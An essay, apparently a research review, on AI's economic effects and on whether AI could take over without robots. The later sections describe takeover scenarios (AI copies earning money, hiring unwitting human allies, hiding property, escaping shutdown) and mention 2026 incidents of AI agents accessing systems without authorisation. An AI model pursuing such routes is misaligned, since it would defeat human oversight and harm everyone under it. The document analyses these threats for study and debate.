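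*Y* = [*aC*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*P*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*Y* is output and *a* is the weight of desk work. ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. The two are substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

Suppose both kinds of work have equal weight (*a* = 0.5) and both start at 1, so output is also 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes *Y* = 1/(0.5/*C* + 0.5/*P*). If AI raises desk work tenfold and physical work stays the same, output is 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. More desk work shrinks the 0.05 towards zero, but the 0.5 remains, so output stays below double its starting level.

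The table gives every result as a multiple of its starting level.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the desk work | Output with 100 times | Highest possible output | Physical workers' wage with 10 times | Value of a unit of desk work with 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 3.3 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit | 2.1 | 0.66 |

Even a doubling of output would be a big change. Spread over 20 years, it would add about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth. Kording and Marinescu cite estimates that computers and the internet added at most one percentage point a year at their peak.

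The limit also depends heavily on the elasticity. With equal weights, it is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, 2.8 at 0.6, 16 at 0.8 and 512 at 0.9, which is too high to matter in practice. So desk work and physical work can be complements, as many economists assume, and AI could still make an economy many times richer by supplying enough desk work. Robots would raise the limit by adding to *P*. AI could also raise it by directing physical workers, if that made them more productive.

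### Who gains and who has to move

The wage columns assume that workers earn what one more unit of their work adds to output. For physical workers this is (1 − *a*)(*Y*/*P*)^(1/σ), where σ is the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, their wages more than triple while output less than doubles, because physical work such as bricklaying is now scarce relative to cognitive work. Their share of all income rises from 50% to 91%. At an elasticity of 2, their wages still double, but their share falls to 24%.

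Desk workers now compete with AI, so their work is worth only as much as the AI's. An hour of it loses 97% of its value at an elasticity of 0.5 and about a third at an elasticity of 2. Anyone who can do a physical job instead has a strong reason to switch.

That switch holds down physical workers' wages. Suppose all the desk workers move, doubling the number of physical workers, but the number of vans, tools and machines stays the same. If labour and equipment matter equally in physical work, twice as many people produce only 41% more (√2 ≈ 1.41). The next table shows physical workers' resulting wage, again as a multiple of its starting level.

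| Elasticity | AI only matches the old amount of desk work | AI triples it | AI raises it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

If AI only replaces office staff, plumbers are worse off because they face twice as much competition and get little in return. They can still come out ahead if AI also makes desk work far more abundant. In this example, former desk workers earn the same as other physical workers, but real desk workers start from higher pay. On Dingel and Neiman's figures, someone who moved from an average job that can be done remotely to an average job that can't would lose about 31% of their pay, before counting any change in wages.

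### When more intelligence stops helping

Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, and Ioana Marinescu, a labour economist, build a fuller version of this model. They assume that AI can eventually do every task that doesn't need a body, while robots improve so slowly that the model can ignore them. Physical and mental work each use people and their own kind of equipment, and people can move freely between the two types of work. When the amount of physical work is fixed, extra intelligence adds less and less to output, which they call intelligence saturation.

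In their baseline, wages first rise and then fall as AI takes over more desk tasks. Workers benefit early on because AI makes the economy more productive and people still have desk work to do. Wages fall later, once most workers have crowded into physical work. They guess that computers had already automated about 14% of desk tasks by 2018, so rising wages today wouldn't rule out a later fall.

The rise and fall in wages is an illustration rather than a forecast. Nobody has measured the elasticity between desk work and physical work, so Kording and Marinescu borrow 0.6 from estimates for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They chose two other numbers to produce the rise and fall, including a weight of only 0.2 for physical work. With a weight of 0.35, wages rise throughout automation. At full automation, wages are higher than they started if the elasticity is 0.5 but far lower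 if it is about 0.9.

The baseline also holds the amount of AI fixed while AI spreads to more tasks. When Kording and Marinescu let AI capital double every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off. When it doubles every two years, wages rise more slowly but still don't fall. Combining this slower growth with an elasticity of 1.33 does make wages fall for a time. If video calls and software can replace visits and objects, output would therefore be higher, but wages from physical work could be lower, at least during the transition.

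The model suggests that investment in physical equipment would help workers. Doubling that investment makes wages rise faster and peak higher, because people who leave office jobs then have equipment to work with.

Their evidence for saturation is weaker than their model's logic. They note that people with very high IQs aren't proportionately more successful, and that research productivity has been falling by 8% to 10% a year even though scientists' computers have kept improving. But how well a slightly cleverer individual does tells us little about what a million cheap, tireless AI office workers could do. Falling research productivity could also mean that the remaining problems are harder, whether or not they require physical work.

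The weight on physical work matters as much as the elasticity. With the baseline elasticity of 0.6 and a weight of 0.2 on physical work, the two-input formula caps output at about 11 times its starting level, rather than two or three times. Output could therefore level off only after an enormous boom.

### Weak links outside the physical world

Charles Jones of Stanford also thinks bottlenecks will slow AI's effects, but they need not involve physical work. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He calls such tasks weak links, because the scarcest task limits the whole process. If he is right, slow growth in the next few years could just as well come from the need for people to check, choose and approve as from a lack of robots.

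Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, test the idea against history. They divide production into many tasks, each of which people or machines can do, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks well below 1. Machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's at theirs. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

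*Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk the researchers gave in February, attributes around half of overall economic growth to automation. To work out which tasks businesses automated and when, the researchers asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a step they call heroic.

The paper then projects growth under two assumptions. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. This explosion happens only once machines have taken over the last weak links. No real economy can have infinite incomes, so the date is best read as the point where the model stops being useful.

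These projections are less reassuring than people sometimes suggest. The 2.5% figure is based on AI automating work at the historical pace, so it doesn't show what would happen if a company built AGI for desk work in 2030. The numbers are also provisional. An earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti estimated that faster growth would make output only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060, but the March version's summary no longer includes those figures.

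Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take weak links. Timothy Taylor finds the argument convincing in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). But Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that even Jones's fastest scenario has growth of only 13% in 2040, and predicts at least 30% because it expects automation to happen earlier than Jones allows. Once robots can also do the physical tasks, the elasticity between human and machine tasks matters far less, because few human tasks remain to hold back growth. The dispute is therefore partly about when capable robots will arrive.

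### If machines can do everything

*We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), defines AGI as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with computing power, and assumes that computers can control machines to do the physical part. His model therefore describes what might happen after robots catch up.

He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Food and energy production are likely bottlenecks, while art, hospitality and, he suggests, academic economics may be supplementary. As computing power grows, the economy automates all the bottlenecks. People may keep some supplementary work, but only at wages low enough that automating it isn't worthwhile.

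Wages don't fall to zero, because computing power has other uses. If replacing an electrician takes a certain amount of computing power, the electrician's work is worth what that computing power could produce elsewhere. But wages stop growing with the economy. Suppose people and computers each contribute 50 to an output of 100. If computing power grows tenfold, output rises to 550 and people still earn 50, so their share drops from 50% to 9%. Another tenfold increase takes it to 1%.

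Restrepo's figures allow a very rough estimate of when this would start to matter. He puts the world's computing capacity at 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. At the lower figure, eight billion brains have 80,000 times the capacity of today's computers. If all computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, as the stock of AI chips recently has, it would match the brains' capacity in nine or ten years, or in about 13 at the higher figure. Labour's share would then be about half, but only if AI and robots could already do everything.

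Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, concludes that workers would on average still earn more than before AGI. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, consider this much less certain. In the past, wages have fallen when automation took over the most expert part of a job. The owners of AI might also gain enough political power to stop workers being paid what their work is worth.

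Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing power alone can keep an economy growing, since rare earth minerals, energy or space may run short. They expect a slow transition because AI may be able to do a job long before it is the cheapest way to do it. They cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already perform. The study found that people would remain better value for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

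These models make different assumptions, but in all of them, output grows more slowly than AI's abilities while AI does desk work and robots lag. Workers whose skills remain scarce can do well during this period, but office workers could still lose their jobs.

### Slow growth and heavy job losses

AI could eliminate many jobs while adding little to output. Jones and Tonetti explain that a firm replaces a worker as soon as a machine becomes slightly cheaper, so it gains almost nothing at first. If an employee costs $50,000 a year and an AI costs $49,000, the firm saves 2% and the employee loses the whole salary. The larger gains come later, as the machine improves.

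Across the whole economy, too, AI could eliminate many jobs while saving firms relatively little. Remote-capable jobs account for 37% of American jobs and 46% of wages. If AI replaced everyone in those jobs at 90% of the cost, firms would save 4.6% of the total wage bill. Economists looking only at output might call this a modest effect.

Most growth models can't show what would happen to displaced workers. Kording and Marinescu assume that these workers find physical jobs at once, but acknowledge that switching jobs is costly. A bookkeeper can't become an electrician in a month, and a 60-year-old may never be able to carry bricks.

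How fast AI replaces jobs matters as much as how many it replaces. If people work for about 40 years, half of today's desk workers will retire within 20 years, but only about an eighth will retire within five. If the change is slow, employers could shrink many occupations just by hiring fewer beginners, which would mostly affect young people looking for their first job. A fast change would also put experienced people out of work.

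### Can AI do the work, and do firms use it?

The Remote Labor Index, published by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in October 2025, measures how much freelance desk work AI can finish. It gave AI agents 240 real projects, including animation, architecture and data analysis, and human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this result is a useful baseline but weak evidence of what AI can do now.

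Kording and Marinescu list experiments in which AI raised productivity in particular jobs by 15% to 56%, but effects across whole economies have been much smaller. Danish administrative records showed no effect on employment in firms that adopted chatbots, and workers who used the chatbots saved about 3% of their time. In a nationally representative American survey from August and November 2024, AI users reported saving 5.4% of their time, which came to 1.4% across all workers. These figures imply that about a quarter of workers used AI.

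Kording and Marinescu regard these small effects as consistent with intelligence saturation. The effects are equally consistent with chatbots that weren't yet good at most office work and that most people didn't use. Better AI and wider use should increase the effects, but not by much if saturation is the cause.

Adoption has grown since, without an obvious jump in profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports that AI use among American firms of all sizes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. The large companies may need more time, since they have to reorganise work as well as buy software.

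Software development is the best place to look for bottlenecks because it is the desk work that AI has changed most. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, 2.8 times as much coding would raise output by 47%, which is more than the 30% rise in releases, so these other tasks may limit software even more than the simple example suggests.

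All of this work happens on computers, so a lack of robots can't be the bottleneck. The bottleneck may be that AI is still poor at the other tasks, in which case better models will remove it. But if it is how many new apps people want, even perfect AI programmers wouldn't raise downloads much.

### Jobs so far

A Wall Street Journal survey of prominent economists found them almost evenly divided on whether AI is already reducing employment, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*. Jason Furman judged the overall effect "small to zero", while David Autor expected effects within five to ten years and warned that institutions weren't prepared. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* advises treating even the most robust early findings as weak signals, because the effects of earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data.

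The best-known sign of trouble comes from "Canaries", a 2025 Stanford study. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the payroll company ADP to compare workers of different ages in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen behind, while older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. The August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", puts the young workers' employment 19% below that of their peers. This does not mean that overall employment fell by 19%.

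This pattern fits the idea that employers first use AI for simple tasks they used to give to beginners. Remote work could also help explain it, because the jobs most exposed to AI are mostly ones that people can do from home. Employers may find it harder to train beginners who are rarely in the office, or may hire people abroad instead. However, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025 in occupations that don't lend themselves to remote work. Remote work is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although it could account for part of the gap.

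In the 2025 study, young people's employment held steady or grew in less exposed occupations, including physical ones such as health aides. Kording and Marinescu also cite data from Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot showing that people use AI less in transport, food preparation and healthcare support, and that it is less applicable to that work.

But workers don't yet seem to be crowding into physical jobs. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline, AI can lower wages only if the share of people doing physical work rises. They discuss a 2025 study that found employers wanted fewer people for the jobs most exposed to AI, but firms using AI grew and hired more people overall. Firms that didn't use it grew less, so the share of employment in occupations such as preparing and serving food fell. By Kording and Marinescu's test, AI should have raised average wages so far, even if it made life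 harder for some beginners.

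## Could AI take over the world without robots?

People who lose their jobs to AI can still vote, protest or retrain. They would have far less say after an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against its will. Many people find this far-fetched because software has no hands, which is also why they think plumbers' jobs are safe. That objection is stronger for some disasters than for others, because some take much more physical work.

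*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but can't regain control. Serious harm that people can recover from is easier to cause than either.

| Outcome | Physical requirement | Does it need new robots? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Access to equipment that computers already control | No |
| Lasting loss of human control | Enough force or influence to stop people from taking control back | Not if enough people cooperate, or have already put AI in charge of important machines |
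| Human extinction, with AI surviving | Mines, power stations and chip factories that run without people | Yes, or some other technology that replaces human labour |

In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security expert Schneier worries about AI and robotics because they affect the physical world directly and are vulnerable to "class breaks", in which one flaw exposes every system of the same kind. Cars and power stations already contain computers, so an AI could do serious harm through them without a humanoid robot. Whether AI needs a body matters mainly for achieving AGI and disrupting the economy.

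### The objection that AI has no body

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made the best-known version of this objection in a talk about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He said that Stephen Hawking was brilliant but couldn't talk a cat into a carrier. If great intelligence gives so little power over a cat, an AI without a body may have little power over us. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeated the example.

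The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, replied in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that an internet connection would be enough for an AI to take over without robots. People already use the internet to trade shares, rent computers and hire staff they never meet. An AI that needed to get a cat into a carrier could pay someone to do it on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. People are also easier to influence than cats, because they respond to arguments, wages and threats.

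Taking over the world would require far more than hiring someone to catch a cat. In an article for Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee argued that a takeover requires "manpower, infrastructure, natural resources" and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. One reader compared the arrival of AI to the arrival of Europeans in North America. Another replied that the Europeans had brought their guns with them and would have needed decades to make any without modern tools.

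*Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses how people argue about AI risk, includes one speaker's version of the objection. Today's AI can't keep itself running without human infrastructure, and the speaker expected superintelligence to arrive before that changed. If civilisation collapsed, AI would then die out while some people survived. This is a serious argument that AI wouldn't cause human extinction, but it doesn't apply to an AI that controls a civilisation and keeps it working.

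### Karnofsky's reply

The fullest reply to the objection is Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. Karnofsky supposes that AI systems coordinate with one another to try to overthrow humanity. He argues only that they could succeed, and leaves why they would try to other essays. He assumes that the AI can do only what a person working remotely from a computer can do, so his argument doesn't depend on superintelligence.

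Much of the AI's strength would come from how many copies could run at once. Karnofsky assumes that training the first such AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's 5 billion working-age people.

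These figures are very uncertain. If each copy needed 10¹⁶ calculations a second, which is the lower of Restrepo's estimates for a human brain, the same computing power would run only about 3 million copies for a year. That is still more than the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves.

Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, for example by trading or selling inventions, and to recruit human allies. The copies would use both to get property and servers that nobody could easily shut down, and then grow until they could overpower everyone else. He compares the copies to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who could reach us only through the internet. He thinks we should worry if such people wanted to bring down our civilisation.

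Keeping the number of AIs small might not prevent a takeover. Karnofsky quotes Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The world would be full of computers that could run human-level AI, so a single system that escaped control could copy itself and earn the money to run more copies.

Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* also argues that an AGI could pose a risk even if it can't invent radically new weapons, manipulates people no better than the best human con artist and improves itself only a little.

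### Where people could refuse or notice

People would have little reason to stop the early steps of Karnofsky's plan. One of Lee's readers pointed out that he could work remotely and use the money to hire people in cities he would never visit. An AI could do the same, and each customer or worker would see only an ordinary transaction. Banks and landlords check their customers' identities, but a human ally could sign the papers. Karnofsky notes that the property would then officially belong to a person, making it harder for the authorities to detect.

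Only some allies would know what they were helping with. It is much easier to deceive people when each of them does a small, harmless-looking task than when they work together in one place on something that only an army would need.

Lee's main criticism concerns the step from money to military power. In a comment apparently by him, Understanding AI argues that even an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers couldn't simply build a factory for killer robots. A large factory needs a permit nearly everywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and know what the factory was for. The workers would figure out what they were making, and some would report it. A remote island would need a port and an airport first, and the American government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could produce small arms,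 but a global war also requires large equipment.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose each person who knows about the plan has a one in 200 chance of reporting it. With 100 such people, the plan would stay secret about 61% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰). With 1,000, it would stay secret less than 1% of the time. A report might not be believed, and people who had been deceived would have less to report. But building an army takes far more than 1,000 people.

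Karnofsky answers that the AIs might not need complete secrecy for long. Once they had enough weapons and allies, governments might hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. He also doubts that warning signs would be enough, because people in civil wars can go from peace to fighting very quickly when they see a chance of winning. In an appendix that he calls necessarily speculative, he discusses how the AIs might use allies, deception and threats to get that far before anyone shut them down. He says little there about the permits and suspicious workers that Lee counts on. Lee admits that a superintelligent AI might think of something he can't.

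A takeover would be much easier if people gave AI the necessary power. Karnofsky considers this the most likely course, because companies will find it profitable to use AI throughout the economy, perhaps including in robots and weapons. Lee agrees that we would be in trouble if we put AI in charge of everything and it turned against us, and he concludes that we should keep it away from weapons and essential infrastructure. One reader objected that this would mean giving up a lot of productivity, which is a reason to expect that some companies and governments won't do it.

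In a September 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo described one way AI could take over without robots. He imagines a company with superintelligent AI paying millions of people to work in special economic zones. The AI would direct them through their phones, so they wouldn't need construction experience. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly suggests that AIs could design robots and manage the people who build them.

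None of this would need to be secret. The workers would know they were building robots, and the government might welcome the project for economic or military reasons. The only thing they might not know is that the AI's goals differed from their own. The permits and suspicious employees that Lee cites are good protection against a hidden army, but they would do little to stop a robot industry that the authorities wanted.

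### AI agents on the loose in 2026

Part of what this argument describes has already happened. In 2026, AI agents accessed real computer systems without authorisation, in some cases while companies were testing the agents' hacking ability.

An AI therefore doesn't need a body to get into other people's computers. In 2022 Karnofsky could only argue that this was plausible.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about takeover. A hacking test rewards agents for finding ways into computers, so their behaviour there is a less reliable guide to what they would do in an ordinary office. Breaking into a computer is also far easier than keeping control of it after the owner finds out, let alone using it to gain the loyalty of thousands of people.

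People did find out what the agents had done. Schneier expects to see new security risks long before they become catastrophic, and quotes Brooks's view that we will first meet many machines that are less intelligent and less belligerent. The incidents fit that expectation, but early warnings help only if people act on them.

### Why extinction is harder than control

Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether AI could kill everyone. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, and asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

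The team found that people would be very hard to wipe out. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team couldn't rule out extinction, but it judged every route immensely difficult and thought none could happen by accident.

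According to Vermeer, an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, controlled the physical systems that could cause it, persuaded people to help and keep quiet, and could carry on without human support. The last condition is necessary because some people would survive the initial disaster, and the AI would still have to act while society was collapsing.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI wouldn't need to kill everyone to take control. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's population of 9 million. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked to decide what to do with everyone else.

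This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses RAND's results to dismiss a takeover. But the example also supports the sceptics, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country. A little violence was enough because everyone could see that more was coming. An AI would still need human soldiers, or machines under its control, to make such a threat believable.

Cotra argues that an AI that killed everyone would need to be self-sufficient before the last person died, or it would not survive either. This gives any AI that aims to survive a strong reason for restraint. It offers less protection against an AI that overestimates what its robots can do, or against people who use AI to cause destruction without caring what happens afterwards.

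### How soon could AI manage without people?

In their debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon AI could become self-sufficient, meaning able to maintain and expand itself without any human work. Cotra thinks this will probably happen within ten years, and in January 2026 she wrote that it might happen within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

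Lee and Cotra agree about more than you would guess from these numbers. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but doubts there would be enough good robots for it to control. In the forecast, Cotra assumes that companies will automate mental and physical work at the same time, and that AI will become much more intelligent in general.

Cotra also expects the AI industry to adopt new technology quickly. In her original post, she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread use there by more than a couple of years once AI was capable enough. Chip designers and AI companies don't have to win over the public as a taxi service does, and they are already trying to automate their own work. If a supplier moved too slowly, an AI company could try to take over that part of production.

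**How many people would AI need?** Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, including those who mine the materials, make the chips and supply the power. Nobody has a reliable figure, so she wants someone to map the whole process. She finds it plausible that a future AI civilisation with millions of robots could manage with only thousands of people, who would do the few remaining jobs under its direction.

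Lee thinks it would take far more, because the work is spread all over the world. If a necessary material comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't. Climbing telephone poles and cutting timber also require someone on site. He isn't sure whether the total would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. He says that if an AI needed only a thousand bodies, it could use humanoids that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

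Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire people for the rest and then expand. If 10 million people work in an industry and machines take over 99% of their work, the same output needs only 100,000 people. But if output then grows a hundredfold, the industry needs 10 million people again. Automation can therefore make each worker far more productive for a long time without making people unnecessary.

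Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will eventually do the remaining tasks too. Programmers wrote separate software for arithmetic and for chess, but language models learned to code, write essays and answer history questions at about the same time, because their training covered all of these. She expects robots trained on a wide range of physical tasks to learn them together in a similar way. Lee accepts that this is possible and would take rapid growth in cheap, reliable humanoids as a sign that he was wrong. He says even robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

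**Tacit knowledge.** Lee asks us to imagine that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving their machines and textbooks behind. It might take the rest of humanity decades to get the factories working again. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which setting prevents a particular fault in a particular machine. Economists and philosophers call this tacit knowledge, and an AI that had read every textbook might still lack it.

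Cotra answers that companies may train AI on this knowledge directly, because automating such skilled work would be profitable. Alternatively, AI may become intelligent enough to rediscover it, doing the job badly at first and improving through experiments.

Lee questions how profitable it would be to automate chip factories further, since they have probably automated most of their routine tasks already. Replacing the remaining staff would save their salaries but might not produce chips any faster. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, replied that a lack of trained people is one obstacle to building more factories in the United States. Cotra added that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the largest manufacturer, can supply. But Lee suspects that if the obstacle is knowledge that experts can't easily explain even to other people, it will be hard to pass on to an AI too.

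Lee's thought experiment probably overstates the difficulty, because in it all the experts vanish at once. An AI that had worked beside them for ten years could have learned a great deal, but that depends largely on whether AI gets better at learning on the job, which today's models do poorly. Collier also pointed out that chip factories depend on thousands of less profitable suppliers, and companies have less reason to train AI for each of them.

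Cotra doesn't think AI would necessarily need robots to become self-sufficient. A superintelligent AI might direct people and machines in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. She finds it hard to justify giving this a very low probability. Lee thinks sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution eventually, but that this might require an entirely different kind of technology and take decades.

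Both sides use birds to make their case. Lee observes that we can build fast aeroplanes but not a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Human hands may be similarly hard to copy, since they heal after a cut and we don't know how to manufacture anything that does. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that planes are very useful even though they can't repair themselves as birds do, so robots needn't match the human body in every way. He is right that a useful machine doesn't have to copy nature, but a self-sufficient AI would still need something to repair its machines.

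Lee's forecast seems more plausible for the robot route. Even once robots are capable enough, building 100 million of them could take well over a decade. Cotra could still be right if AI needed far fewer machines, or if production grew much faster. The route without robots is harder to judge, because nobody has any data on how long it would take. The possibility of that route is a good reason to be less confident than Lee that the next 20 years are safe, but it doesn't support any particular date.

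### Needing people is not the same as obeying them

Even AI systems that wanted to replace humanity would have a practical reason to keep people alive until they could run the economy without human workers. According to a comment on the essay *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, automating the economy would be harder for AI than killing us.

An AI's need for human workers wouldn't protect everyone. If it needed 10 million people to keep its mines, factories and power stations running, that would be about one in 800 people alive today. It would also need others to feed and care for those workers, but perhaps not all 8 billion of us.

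An AI that depended on people for physical work could still be in charge of them. Kings depended on farmers for food, and the farmers still had to obey them. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work. Lee hopes people would refuse to work under an AI's direction, but many might accept the work as an ordinary, well-paid job, especially if they had just lost an office job to AI.

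Workers can use an AI's dependence on them only if they realise what is happening and act together. If the AI running the plumbing firm's office also ran every other firm in the country, a plumber who refused to work for it could be replaced the next day. If all the plumbers refused, they could stop the system, but they might have to organise the strike using phones and bank accounts that AI also controlled.

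They would also have to survive the strike. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists human dependence on AI as one reason a simple off switch may not be enough. If AI managed the food supply, hospitals and electricity, trying to switch it off could hurt people before it disabled the AI.

The balance of power would shift further toward AI as it needed fewer people. An AI would find it very hard to coerce or buy the loyalty of tens of millions of workers in hundreds of countries and industries. In the debate with Lee, Cotra says that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious concern. An AI that wanted to be free of human control would therefore have a reason to automate the remaining jobs, and people might help it simply because automation was profitable.

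## Are jobs and takeover worth debating now if AGI is decades away?

Lee's median forecast is that AI will depend on human workers for another 50 years. AI could displace office workers or gain control of important systems long before it can manage without people altogether, so jobs and takeover may be worth debating now even if he is right. Sceptics and their opponents disagree about whether anyone can prepare usefully so far in advance.

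### The case for waiting

Andrew Ng, who helped start the AI laboratory Google Brain, is the best-known defender of waiting to work on these risks. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, a 2015 interview, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Overcrowding might kill many people there in a few hundred years, he said, but working on it now wouldn't be productive. His argument depends on how little we know about the problem as well as how far off it is. Nobody can plan a Martian city well without knowing how people will live there. Similarly, nobody in 2015 could test the safety of today's language models, because they didn't exist.

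Governments that act early can also restrict the wrong thing. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan cite encryption as an example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). In the 1990s, American officials feared that encryption would hide criminals' messages. The government controlled exports of encryption software, proposed back doors into private communications and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action later undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

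Early rules may also suit the largest companies. NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026) reports Ng's view that companies exaggerate AI's dangers partly to get governments to block free models that compete with their own. That possible motive is a good reason to read companies' proposals carefully, but it doesn't show whether their warnings are true. Ng also described the warnings of September 2026 as a wave of publicity. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, saw people imitating one another rather than coordinating.

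Debating distant dangers can also take attention away from present ones. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that researchers have limited resources and should address more urgent harms first. Lawmakers, at least, can consider both. As Constantin points out, a single paragraph of the EU's AI Act lists cyberattacks and help with biological weapons alongside loss of human control. But research money and officials' time are harder to divide, so the objection still has some force.

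*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives a broader reason not to prepare mainly for superintelligence. They worry that defending against it could make ordinary dangers worse. If a government lets only a few companies have powerful AI, for instance, it can watch them more easily, but those companies gain more power and one flaw in a widely used model can affect everybody. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to build resilience, which is society's ability to limit harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades.

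### The case for starting now

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares the arrival of AGI to that of a superior alien civilisation. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the aliens email humanity to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends an out-of-office reply. Few of us would think that sensible. Even with the aliens decades away and almost nothing known about them, we would at least try to find out more. Russell also objects that Ng's comparison ignores what AI companies are trying to do. In his version, we are already planning to move everyone to Mars but haven't considered what they will breathe.

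The alien story assumes a certainty that sceptics dispute in the case of AGI. The aliens have told us they are coming, but we can't be as sure that AGI will arrive or be dangerous. Still, the story shows that distance in time alone is a poor reason to ignore a problem.

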